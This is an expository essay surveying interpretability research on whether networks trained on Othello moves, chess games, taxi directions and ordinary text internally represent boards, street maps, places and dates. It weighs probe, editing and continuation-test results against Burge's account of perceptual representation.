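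In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) trained his own network and tested how far such edits can go. Editing one square sometimes changed another. In one example he flipped the disc in a corner, which should have left the legal moves as they were, but the edit also flipped its diagonal neighbor, and the network gave a legal move a low probability. That output was correct for the board its activations now encoded, though not for the board he intended. Baldwin couldn't tell whether the network doesn't keep the two squares fully separate or the probe had picked up a correlation between them.

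Flipping ten or more discs one by one was infeasible, so Baldwin tried replacing the whole board at once. A linear probe is a matrix that turns 512 activations into a board, and its approximate inverse turns a board into 512 activations. He used the inverse to compute activations for a position from a different game, then overwrote the network's activations at the last move with them. The output still separated legal from illegal moves on the new board, though with errors.

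Across roughly 28,000 such replacements, the results depended heavily on the layer and were cleanest after layers 4 and 5. If he replaced the board earlier, the later layers mostly rebuilt the real position from the earlier moves. If he replaced it later, the new activations lacked other information that the network needs to work out legal moves. The board seems to be a real step in the computation, but only in the network's middle layers.

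### Many small rules

A person would find the position by replaying the game and flipping discs after each move, but a network with eight layers can't replay sixty moves in sequence. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) tentatively conclude in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the network instead uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

Lin and colleagues describe one such rule in detail. If someone has played a4, and b4 and c4 are both occupied, the network shifts its reading of b4, c4 and d4 toward "belongs to the opponent". The rule is often right but sometimes wrong, for instance when b4 belongs to the current player. In those cases the network gets the squares right only in later layers. Lin and colleagues also saw the reading for a given square rise and fall from layer to layer, as one would expect of a network that adds up many fallible rules.

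The Othello model seems to predict legal moves in a similar way. A move is legal when at least one line of discs around the square has the right pattern, and there are 1,036 such patterns across the board. Lin and colleagues found single units in layers 4 to 6 that detect groups of patterns making the same move legal. These units cover about three quarters of all patterns almost perfectly. Other units respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

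The network doesn't always work out the board before the moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which all 64 squares are first correct with the layer at which the list of legal moves is. From about the middle of the game, the moves are sometimes correct first, and this becomes more common toward the end. They suspect that simpler rules are enough once most of the remaining empty squares are legal. Editing the board representation still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network was still using it.

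Does using a bag of rules count against saying that the network represents the position? One commenter on Lin and colleagues' post argued that the network's design largely forces this approach. All moves pass through the layers in parallel, so the finished boards for earlier moves are not available when the network computes the current one. It has to start from partial results, and rules that are probably right are one kind of partial result.

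On Burge's account, too, a network that relies on these rules could still represent the board, because his criterion is what the final state varies with. The visual system has been proposed to use a similar rule, treating the brightest surface in view as white, and that rule fails for a sheet of black paper with nothing brighter around it. The network's rules do predict errors in unusual positions, where a researcher could look for them.

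### Two move orders, one position

Different games can lead to the same board, which makes the invariance test easy to set up. Take f5 d6 c3 d3 c4 and f5 d6 c4 d3 c3, in which Black plays c3 and c4 in opposite orders. The disc on d4 changes color on each of the last three moves in both games, though along different lines:

| Move | c3-first game | c4-first game | d4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
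| 3, Black | c3 flips d4 on the diagonal to e5 | c4 flips d4 on the row to e4 | black |
| 4, White | d3 flips d4 on the column to d5 | d3 flips d4 on the column to d5 | white |
| 5, Black | c4 flips d4 on the row to e4 | c3 flips d4 on the diagonal to e5 | black |

Both games end with Black on c3, c4, d4, e4, e5 and f5 and White on d3, d5 and d6. White moves next and can legally play b3, b5, f3, f4, g5 or g6.

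The activations must differ because the last token is c4 in one game and c3 in the other. The test is whether the probe decodes the same state for all 64 squares from both games, and whether editing the representation of one square has the same effect in both. If Lin and colleagues are right, the two games trigger different rules on the way to the same board, so the probe's readings should differ in the early layers and agree by the sixth.

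No one seems to have published a comparison of probe readings from different games that reach the same board, but the probes' accuracy gives an indirect answer. The best linear probe is 99.6% accurate per square, so it misreads about one square in every four boards. If pairs of games that reach the same board are no harder to read than other positions, the probe's readings should differ on at most one square in every two pairs, on average. There is much less reason to expect agreement for the network trained on championship games, where six squares per board are misread. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Vafa and others in which that network, unlike the one trained on synthetic games, predicts a move after one opening but not after another that reaches the same board.

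This pair of games is also an easy test. Both games have the same unordered list of who played where, so a state that held only that list would pass. The pair that differs on e5 is therefore needed too, because its two games have the same list but different boards.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, come closest to testing both at once, though on predictions rather than activations. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small sample of labeled games, and examined its predictions for other games. If the network generalizes by position, it should predict the same label for two games that reach the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a network already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, and one that started from random weights scored 0.71. For distinguishing different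 boards, the trained network scored 0.62 and the random one 0.84.

The trained network did poorly, and Vafa and colleagues found a pattern in its errors. It tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. When they trained a network further to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. They conclude that it often recovers "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

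The result doesn't contradict the probes, because the activations encode the latest move and the move number as well as the board, and further training on a few random labels can use any of the three. It shows that the network doesn't favor the board when trained on a new task. It doesn't show whether the part of the activations that encodes the board changes between the c3-first and c4-first games. These networks may also have been weaker to begin with, judging by the paper's report that about 90% of their top predictions were legal, far below the figure Li and colleagues report.

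### Is a board position distal?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the board as an external state that the network tracks. This is reasonable because the program that generated the synthetic games had to keep a board, or something equivalent, in memory to work out which moves were legal. The position after four moves was therefore one of the causes of the fifth token. The network received only tokens, but its activations correspond to the board positions that helped cause them. A frog's internal state is similarly related to a fly through the image on its retina.

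Othello-GPT differs from perceptual systems in that its input is unambiguous. A luminance of 50 can come from black, gray or white paper, depending on the light, whereas an Othello transcript is compatible with exactly one position. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a fixed update rule that turns a sequence of moves into a board, so the board is a function of the input. For the same reason, Burge denied that cases like the turning fruit fly involve representation. By that standard, Othello-GPT computes a complicated property of its input and has no constancy.

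Burge's underdetermination concerns the single stimulus. Even with the visual system's principles fixed, a stimulus leaves open whether the paper is black, gray or white, whereas a transcript leaves nothing about the Othello position open once training has fixed the model's weights. A defender can reply that the rules of Othello are not in the input. Someone who received a stack of transcripts and no rules couldn't say what color the disc on e5 is, and many different rules would fit the first few games. That is true of training, but it doesn't make any particular transcript ambiguous for the trained model.

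The transcript would again underdetermine the board if the actual board could differ from the one the rules imply. Suppose a player in a club game forgets to flip a disc and nobody notices. Later moves fit the discs on the table, so one of them may eventually look illegal to anyone who replays the transcript by the rules. A careful reader could infer the mistake from that move. A network whose state shifted to match the discs on the table would come much closer to constancy.

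The random-move program never makes such slips, so the synthetic network had no chance to learn about them. In a related test, Cao and colleagues measured the distance between the activations at successive moves in games that contain an illegal move. A score based on these distances ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The activations therefore respond somewhat to illegal moves, but this result doesn't show whether the network revises its board.

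### The strength of the players

Adam Karvonen's chess model (2024) learned from 16 million human games on the website Lichess. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that its predicted move is legal 99.8% of the time and that a linear probe can read the board from its activations. Karvonen also found that the activations encode the players' skill, which the moves do not determine.

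Li and colleagues' synthetic Othello games did not reflect any player's skill. In human chess games, a beginner may leave a queen undefended where a master would not, so an estimate of the players' strength improves prediction of the next move.

The moves of a game determine the board position but not the players' strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all players are strong, that strong players blunder on 5% of their moves, and that weak players blunder on 20%. After ten moves without a blunder, the odds that a player is strong are (0.95/0.80)¹⁰, or about 5.6 to 1, a probability of 85%. The other 15% are weak players, who may have made exactly the same moves. An estimate of skill has to favor the more common cause of those moves and will sometimes be wrong, just as the visual system's principles are.

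But the state might instead reflect the quality of the moves so far, which is a property of the transcript, rather than the player who made them. A researcher could test this by checking whether the estimate stays the same for one player across cautious games and wild ones, where blunders are more likely.

Baldwin built a controlled version of this problem for Othello. He gave each simulated player a favorite corner, and players chose the legal square closest to it 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. He trained a new network on 5 million such games, and a probe identified the favorite corner with 99% accuracy. But probes on the network trained only on unbiased games reached 93%, because discs pile up near the favorite corner and the corner can be inferred from the board position.

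Steering was also harder. Baldwin could push the network's top choice from the top left toward the top right, but the old favorite remained more probable than other legal moves. He found no setting that fully reversed the preference, and pushing too hard made all moves about equally probable, legal or not. The edit also changed the board state that the probes decoded, so the corner preference and the board state were not cleanly separate, at least in the probe and possibly in the network.

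### How the case fares on the five tests

The network trained on synthetic games passes the baseline test. Its linear code for "mine" and "yours" recovers most of the information that a record of placements misses. Static vectors for the moves would do poorly on games like the f6-first and f4-first pair, because both games contain the same four tokens and averaging the vectors gives them the same representation.

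The synthetic network probably passes the invariance test, judging by its probes' accuracy across many random games, but a direct comparison of two move orders is missing. The championship network probably fails the test on a fair number of boards.

Probes that get 99.6% of squares right must usually detect a change like the one on e5. It is less certain that they distinguish boards with the same legal moves, because training a network to predict moves does the least to make it represent those boards differently.

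The strongest result is that the models use their representations of the board to predict moves. Changing the represented state of one square changes the predicted moves to match, even on boards that no game can reach. Replacing the whole represented board works less cleanly, and researchers can only partly control the effect of player preference.

Where the board differs from a simple record of placements, the network's internal state follows the board. Where the board differs from the set of legal moves, Vafa and colleagues' evidence suggests that the network leans toward the legal moves when it learns something new. The board can never differ from what the full transcript and the rules imply, so for Burge's purposes the test cannot distinguish a representation of the board from a representation of what they imply. A player's skill could differ from what the transcript suggests, but the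 evidence about skill is much thinner.

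## A street map in a model trained on taxi directions

Taxi directions, unlike Othello moves, describe a physical place. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could learn Manhattan's streets from directions alone. They built the training sequences from the pickup and dropoff points of New York taxi rides in early 2014 and a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination, the turns between them as compass directions (N, NE, E and so on) and a stop token.

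The taxi records don't include the routes, so a program generated them. One set contains the shortest path for each ride. Another contains shortest paths recalculated after random delays on the streets, to imitate traffic. For the largest set, 91 million sequences, the program picked a random street at each corner instead of using the real rides. A separate network, built like OpenAI's GPT-2, was trained on each set.

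All three networks look competent by the usual checks. The turn they assign the highest probability is legal almost 100% of the time. Given new pairs of origin and destination, they produce valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network are the shortest. Linear probes identify the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time.

### Two tests on continuations

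Making legal next moves is weak evidence that a model represents the state of a game. In one variant of Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column with space left is legal. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations, relying on the Myhill-Nerode theorem from formal language theory. The theorem implies that, once redundant states of a finite system are merged, any two remaining states have at least one continuation that is valid from one but not the other, though it may be long. In the taxi case, a state is the current corner together with the destination.

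The compression measure works as follows:

1. Pick a state and two different routes of equal length that lead to it.
2. Sample 30 continuations from the network after the first route, using only turns to which it gives a probability above 1%.
3. Check that the network also gives each of those turns more than 1% after the second route.

The pair fails if a single turn falls below the threshold.

The distinction test compares two different states. Suppose a taxi can go north and then east from one corner, but from another it can go north and not then east. The continuation "north, east" separates the two corners, and "north" does not. Recall is the share of separating continuations that the network accepts after a route to the first corner and rejects after a route to the second. Precision is the share of continuations the network treats this way that are also separating on the real streets.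 If 20 continuations separate the corners on the real streets and the network finds 15 of them, recall is 0.75. If the network also treats 10 others as separating, precision is 15/25, or 0.6.

Compression tests invariance in the model's outputs, using different routes that end at the same place, while distinction tests contrast, using routes that end at different places. But a continuation depends on everything the network computes to produce it, so a network can fail compression for reasons unrelated to how it represents the corner where the two routes meet.

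| Network | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network tells states apart almost perfectly, but in half the cases it treats two routes to the same state differently. Its compression score is perfect when continuations are one turn long, so the failures appear only in longer ones. Lowering the threshold from 1% to one in a million raises its compression to 0.99 but cuts its recall to 0.11, because it then accepts nearly every continuation. No setting gave a good score on all the measures.

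The Othello rows come from Li and colleagues' two networks. The one trained on synthetic games scores close to perfect, which supports the invariance its probes had suggested.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. When the statements fixed the whole arrangement, the models found it in 77% to 100% of cases. In the compression test, each model read two different sets of statements that left the same arrangements open, then judged whether a further statement was possible. Compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, and recall on the distinction test ranged from 0.18 to 0.57. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression.

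The 0.21 is less bad than it sounds, because a pair failed if the model disagreed with itself on even one of five further statements. A model that judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, would agree with itself on all five for (0.84² + 0.16²)⁵ ≈ 0.21 of pairs.

### Streets that do not exist

Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the random-walk network's output to see what its errors amounted to. They asked the network for routes between 6,400 random pairs of points and traced each route along the real streets. When a route included a turn that doesn't exist, the tracing program added a street in that direction, ending it where the most later turns in the route would be legal. The resulting map has streets labeled northwest that run east and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. About 2,000 of the routes did not fit on it.

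The researchers tested whether the network represents the map correctly but occasionally gives a wrong direction. They mislabeled random turns in valid routes so that the same share of routes contained errors, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. This rules out isolated errors as the explanation, but the network could still sometimes confuse one intersection with another. It would then give several turns that are legal somewhere else, and the tracing program would join the two places with a street that doesn't exist.

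Forced detours also led the networks to produce fewer valid routes. While a network was producing a route, the researchers sometimes replaced its turn with the legal turn it rated least probable, always leaving a route to the destination. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 6%. The random-walk network was much less affected, but with 75% of turns replaced, only 51% of its routes were valid, or 74% when the replacements were random legal turns.

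### What a network falls back on

A few examples never determine a rule, so a learner has to fill in the rest using its inductive bias, the tendency to favor some rules over others. Vafa and colleagues used this in a 2025 paper to test networks on new tasks. If a network has learned how planets move, a small number of known forces should help it work out the others.

They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of coordinates. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force between planet and sun, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Its force predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit these predictions returned a different one for each of five samples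 of solar systems. One of these, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), doesn't depend on distance. When a simple predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

A planet much lighter than its sun follows the same path whatever its mass, so coordinates reveal almost nothing about that mass. However, the further training included two true forces from each test system, which left only the distance to vary. The network also gave similar answers for systems in very different states in a separate test, which used quantities computed from the planets' positions, velocities and masses. At best, the network seems to be in the position of Kepler, who predicted orbits without a law of force.

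In the same paper's experiment with random labels on Othello boards, the network had a moderate tendency to confuse boards with the same legal moves. On a measure of how well it told different boards apart, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. Four other kinds of network had the same gap.

Another of its results suggests that the network represents the board. The network trained on Othello moves predicted which color had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. A record of the legal moves alone probably wouldn't help that much. The network probably represents much of the board but uses only part of it when it has just a hundred random labels to learn from.

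### Games built to force a mistake

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) targeted networks' weak points directly, whereas detours only push a network off its usual path. They trained 24 networks on chess games, some random and some played by people or chess programs, and had an adversary play White against each. The adversary looks one move ahead and picks the legal move after which the network assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply.

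On ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Against the adversary, every network trained on random games broke the rules in at least 97% of 1,000 games. For the network trained on ten million random games with ordinary next-token prediction, the adversary succeeded 97% of the time, while the strategy used for the taxi detours, playing the least probable move, succeeded only 52% of the time. The detour test can therefore make a network look more robust than it is. In about half of the adversary's successes against this network, the network declared the game over too early, which breaks the rules but is weaker evidence about whether it tracks where the pieces are.

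The network trained on 16 million human games was harder to beat, losing between 38% and 39% of the time. This was partly because the positions resembled those in its training data. When each game started with 60 random legal moves, the rate rose to 86%. Many of the networks also broke down past move 150, the length of the longest game in their training data, which the rules of chess don't explain.

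Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board a probe extracts has little causal role in most of the networks. An adversary that tried to make the probe's board as wrong as possible was weak. Training a probe together with the network made the board almost perfectly readable but hardly improved the network's moves. However, this evidence covers only the last layer. In Othello, replacing the board worked best in the middle layers, so the board a probe reads at the end may be left over from an earlier computation that used it.

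### Lost on a good map

We cannot tell from the taxi network's output whether its map is wrong or whether it has lost its place on a correct one. To find out, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations inside the same random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations recorded when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction in activation space for that intersection. Using these directions, they could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

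To test whether the network uses these directions, the researchers put the taxi at a corner X, one move from its goal. They chose another corner T, also one move from the goal but requiring a different move, then subtracted X's direction from the activations and added T's. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then made the move that leads from T to the goal. It never made that move without the edit, and it did so in 8% of cases when the researchers used random corners' directions instead.

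The network also represents the streets. When the researchers inserted the activation direction for a corner and fed the network a legal move, the direction for the correct next corner grew more than any other for 77% of streets, and was among the five that grew most for 93%. The activations also encode the bearing of the goal. Deleting that bearing left the taxi's moves legal but badly impaired its ability to reach distant destinations.

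Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to crowding. The network fits more than 4,500 corners into a small part of its activations, so the directions representing them overlap, with nearest neighbors about 48 degrees apart on average. If the signal for the true corner weakens, the signal for another corner can become stronger, and the network then predicts turns that are legal at that other corner. These turns are often legal at the true corner too, because corners with the same legal turns tend to be represented by similar directions. This grouping by legal turns, which Vafa and colleagues treat as a shortfall, makes the network's mistakes less likely to produce illegal turns.

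The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its goal. Such positions make up 0.1% of positions on ordinary rides and 5.4% in the trials that produced the imaginary streets. Forced detours and the long continuations in the compression test also lead to such positions. In each of 146 pairs of routes from that test, both routes decoded to the correct shared corner, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. Moving the goal farther away, with the routes unchanged, lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17.

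Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with detours from 63% to 72%. Many failures remained, so either the boost was too crude or the model has some problem besides losing track of where it is.

An added training objective can also reduce the problem. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks trained on the same random walks but also trained to predict their own next activations. They beat ordinary networks on all the measures tested, and the map reconstructed from them was closer to the real one.

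### How much error a map can bear

A tourist map that leaves out the alleys still represents the city. Defenders of these networks can argue that a partial or approximate map is still a map, and that the 2024 study holds them to a standard few maps would meet. The study's compression score is strict. If 30 continuations run to 40 turns each, a pair has to pass 1,200 checks. If errors are independent, a failure rate of about one check in 1,700 would lower the score to 0.50.

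An error rate alone can't settle whether a model represents the world. Skillfully arranged surroundings can fool people about how light a surface is, but nobody concludes that people don't perceive lightness. The chess adversary does something similar, so its 97% does not prove that the networks represent no board. The comparison slightly favors the networks, though, because a chess transcript isn't ambiguous in the way light is.

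The kind of error is more informative. A tourist map that omits an alley omits it whichever way the reader walked there. If a network's state at a corner depended on the route taken, so that a street was present after one approach and missing after another, the state would represent the sequence rather than the place. The random-walk network's compression failures seemed to show this dependence until Beckmann and colleagues found that the network encoded the same corner after both routes.

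The evidence for a map is weaker in the shortest-path network. Researchers using the same method could reliably identify only 13% of intersections from its activations, and detours at one turn in a hundred make a third of its routes fail. The network looks much more like a store of usual routes, combined with information about the goal's direction, than a map. Yet it finds the shortest way 97% of the time, which is a good reason not to judge whether a network has a map by how well it navigates.

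### The taxi networks on the five tests

The random-walk network probably passes the baseline test, though the test is harder to pass here than in Othello. On a regular grid, two blocks north and one east lead to the same corner in any order, so adding a simple tally of turns to the origin would roughly locate a taxi. The studies compare the network with untrained ones, which are a weaker baseline. However, a tally would struggle to give the exact set of legal turns at a corner, which the network's directions encode for 99.4% of intersections.

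The invariance result is the best of any case so far, because the 146 pairs directly compare states after different sequences. In the outputs, invariance holds for short continuations but not for long ones.

The contrast test is easier than the near-perfect distinction scores suggest. Vafa and colleagues drew their pairs of states at random, and two random corners of Manhattan are usually far apart. Neighboring corners with the same legal turns would be a harder test. The network is most likely to mix those up when its signal is weak, though it rarely does so on ordinary rides.

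Editing the activations to change the taxi's encoded position changes the predicted next turn to match the real streets at the new position, so the network trained on random walks passes the use test. The evidence is about as strong as it is for Othello.

Detours test whether a network follows the streets or its training text, because they force the taxi onto routes that the text makes improbable. The network trained on random walks mostly follows the streets, and its share of valid routes falls below 90% only when three quarters of the turns are forced. The network trained on shortest paths follows the text. As in Othello, neither network faces the ambiguity that Burge requires, because the input determines the answer.

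## Cities, dates and stars in the activations of large language models

The synthetic Othello games and the taxi routes came from programs that followed a board or a street map, but ordinary text does not. People rarely mention Lagos or Rigel to report where it is, so a language model trained on their writing can learn locations only incidentally.

### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names, each paired with a place or a date. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the songs, films and books came out between 1950 and 2020, and the headlines ran in the New York Times from 2010 to 2020. For each list they fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token of every name, as described earlier for latitude. The table gives R² on held-out names for probes about 60% of the way through the smallest and largest Llama-2 models.

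| List | Names | Property | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
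| Headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Only the probes were trained on these lists, so any information about a place in the activations came from Llama-2's training text or from the name itself.

The scores rise through the first half of the layers and then level off. A probe with a hidden layer barely improves on the linear one, and for headlines in the smallest model it scores lower, 0.47 against 0.56. A linear probe is therefore enough to recover a city's location, as it is for "mine" and "yours" in Othello but not for black and white.

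Barenholtz fitted probes to the smallest Llama-2 model to predict year of death. They reached an R² of 0.78, but half of their predictions were off by more than 95 years, on a list of dates spanning nearly 2,800 years. He also found that static word vectors alone reach an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the locations of places worldwide.

### Changing the words before a name

To check whether the location survives a change of context, Gurnee and Tegmark put extra words in front of the names. They used requests for the latitude and longitude, hints such as the country or city, and a string of ten random tokens. In another version they wrote the names in capital letters.

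Asking for the location in the prompt made almost no difference to the scores. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a network reading "Los Angeles" has to produce a state that is useful for whatever comes next, whether that is about climate or film studios. Random tokens lowered the scores more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected, and capital letters lowered them less than random tokens did.

Stability across questions is a mild kind of invariance, because no question about Los Angeles makes the input resemble one about Lagos. The drop in probe performance after random tokens is a real failure of stability, although ordinary text seldom puts ten random tokens before a city's name.

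Gurnee and Tegmark also seem to have fitted a new probe for each kind of prompt. If so, the scores show that a probe can recover the location after each kind of prompt, but not whether the same probe would give the same latitude across prompts. Fitting one probe on bare names and applying it to prompted names would test this.

The study includes a better check of invariance, across types of entity. A probe might add up one direction for the latitudes of cities and an unrelated one for the latitudes of lakes, so the researchers fitted probes on every type except one and tested them on the remaining type.

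They measure proximity error, the share of all places whose predicted locations are closer to a lake's true position than the lake's own predicted location is. Random predictions score 0.5. For the largest model, the error on worldwide places rose from 0.11 to 0.15 when the probe was trained without that type of place. The error for songs, films and books rose more, from 0.16 to 0.27. The small rise for places suggests that cities and lakes share a direction for latitude, much as Burge says that a red circle and a blue square can look equally far away.

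### Leaving out a whole country

If the activations held only one on-off feature per country, a probe trained without any Kenyan towns would have no coefficient for Kenya and could not place a Kenyan town. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, the largest model's proximity error more than doubled, from 0.07 to 0.16, but was still far better than chance. For dates, leaving out a whole century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

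When they plotted the missing countries, each was in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong place. They take this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout, which the probe must learn to convert into latitude and longitude. But they concede that features for larger regions, such as West Africa or Scandinavia, could produce the same plots.

Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving whole continents out of the data used to fit the probe. If latitude rose steadily along one direction in the activations, the probe should also work on the missing continent. For Llama-2, as for everything else he tested, the predictions were worse than always guessing the average of the places left out. Within single countries, the probe's latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35.

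So the activations probably hold something coarser than a coordinate grid. Gurnee and Tegmark guess that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gives some support to this guess. Instead of assuming that the model uses latitude or years, his method searches for whatever function of the place or date the activations encode best. With z for the date, x for the activations and f for a smooth function of z, it minimizes

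Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + penalties on large w and on sharply curved f

over f, w and b together. The function f must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise setting f and w to zero would fit perfectly. The method then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

For American places in the smallest Llama-2 model, the best function was easier to read from the activations than latitude or longitude. After Modell rotated the 32 best functions to make them simpler, many picked out a single state each. For release dates, the best function was almost the year, but the rotated functions separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. States and decades are also the units people use when they write about American towns and pop music, so a defender of the textual reading would have predicted similar results.

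### Pushing a city away from its location

None of these checks show that the model uses the location. To test whether it does, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single units whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. They set these units to zero one at a time and searched Wikipedia text for the passages where this worsened next-token prediction most.

For one unit that follows location, most of the ten worst cases were descriptions of climate. After a phrase about a "tropical savanna climate", for example, the network has to produce the code Aw from the Köppen classification. Without the unit, the network's loss on that token rose by 2.1, which cut the probability of the right code by a factor of about eight (e²·¹ ≈ 8). For another unit, the worst cases were phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", followed by "Europe". The network evidently uses these units to choose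 words that depend on region. But these are only the ten worst cases for each unit, and climates and continents are coarse categories.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tried to change the locations that two small models represent for cities. The models were GPT-Neo, which predicts the next word, and DeBERTa-v2, which fills in missing words. After fitting probes for latitude and longitude, they adjusted a city's activations step by step, as Li and colleagues had done with Othello boards, moving them either toward or away from values that the probes would decode as the true location.

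In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last-layer activations. Nudging an earlier layer's activations toward the city's true location made the classifier more accurate, nudging them away made it less accurate, and random changes had no effect. When the researchers nudged Tokyo toward Buenos Aires, the classifier scored Argentina and Brazil higher and Japan, China and South Korea lower, though not by enough to change its answer. These are the right kind of shifts, but the researchers built the classifier themselves, so the result shows little about what GPT-Neo itself does with a location.

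The next-word test avoids this problem. GPT-Neo completed sentences of the form "[city and region] is located in the country of". Its accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero, after 80 nudges away from the true location, and rose by 0.18 percentage points after 80 nudges toward it.

The score that the network turns into a probability also changed unevenly. For the correct country, it fell by 9.25 on average in one direction and rose by 0.0118 in the other. If the scores for other words don't change, that rise increases the odds of the right answer by about 1%.

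Chen and colleagues' figures count against their suggestion that GPT-Neo was already close to the best it could do. If accuracy fell by 50 points to nearly zero, it must have started near 50%. GPT-Neo was therefore naming the wrong country for about half the cities, and correcting the location fixed almost none of those errors.

The lopsidedness may come partly from the method. If the probe already reads a city's location fairly well, moving the activations toward the true location changes them only a little, while moving them away can change them without limit. Pushing activations far outside their usual range will ruin the output whatever they encode, and the researchers report no comparison with random changes of the same size for this test.

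*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains why interventions in both directions matter. Worse answers after an intervention that removes information are evidence that the model uses that information. Better answers after an intervention that moves the state toward the truth are evidence that the state had been misrepresenting something. Only a state that represents a city's location, rather than merely correlating with it, can put the city in the wrong place, and correcting that error should improve the model's answers. By this standard, Chen and colleagues have fair evidence of use and almost none of misrepresentation.

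*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also objects to scoring answers by whether they are true. It argues that success for models trained only to predict text should be measured by how probable an answer is in text.

### Changing the year of Karl Popper's birth

Editing works better on dates. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and looked for directions in the activations that predict the model's own answer, right or wrong. Seven directions were enough to predict the birth years it gave with an R² of 0.91.

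They then shifted the activations along one direction at a time. Without a shift, the 13-billion-weight model correctly gave Popper's birth year as 1902. Increasingly large shifts along one of the directions changed the answer to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012, eighteen years after he died. Across 100 people, the size of the shift and the year in the answer had a rank correlation of 0.84. The correlation for longitude was only 0.55.

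Editing a model's activations to raise its population estimate can make the answer jump to a familiar number. Asked how many people live in Zittau, a town in eastern Germany, the model answers 40,000. When its activations were shifted upward, it answered 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui think it plausible that these numbers appear because training text so often gives them as the populations of China and the Earth.

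Edits also changed other properties. In the 13-billion-weight model, shifting the birth year moved the death year with a correlation of 0.68. This is partly expected, since people born later usually die later. But in the smaller Llama 2 model, the average effect was 0.65 on the intended property and 0.53 on unrelated ones. The gap was wider in the larger model. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some of the edited directions encode only whether a number is large or small. An edit along such a direction would change the latitude the model states without making it represent the place as farther north.

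Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment with a single time unit had covered three famous works. Modell tested 1,400 songs, films and books, 200 from each decade, in the same small Llama-2 model. His functions of the date come with directions in the activations, and together they give each year z a point φ(z). As z runs from 1950 to 2020, these points trace a curve. To steer the model toward a year, he added that year's point to the activations x at the end of the title:

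x ← x + 100 · φ(z)

He did this for every year from 1950 onward at each of the 32 layers, and counted an edit as successful to the extent that the model gave a year within two years of the target. The edits worked best around layers 8 and 14, depending on the decade of the work. They had no effect from layer 20 on, presumably because the network has by then copied what it needs from the title to the end of the sentence. Success also depended heavily on the target year, and steering toward the 1950s made the model less likely to answer with a year at all.

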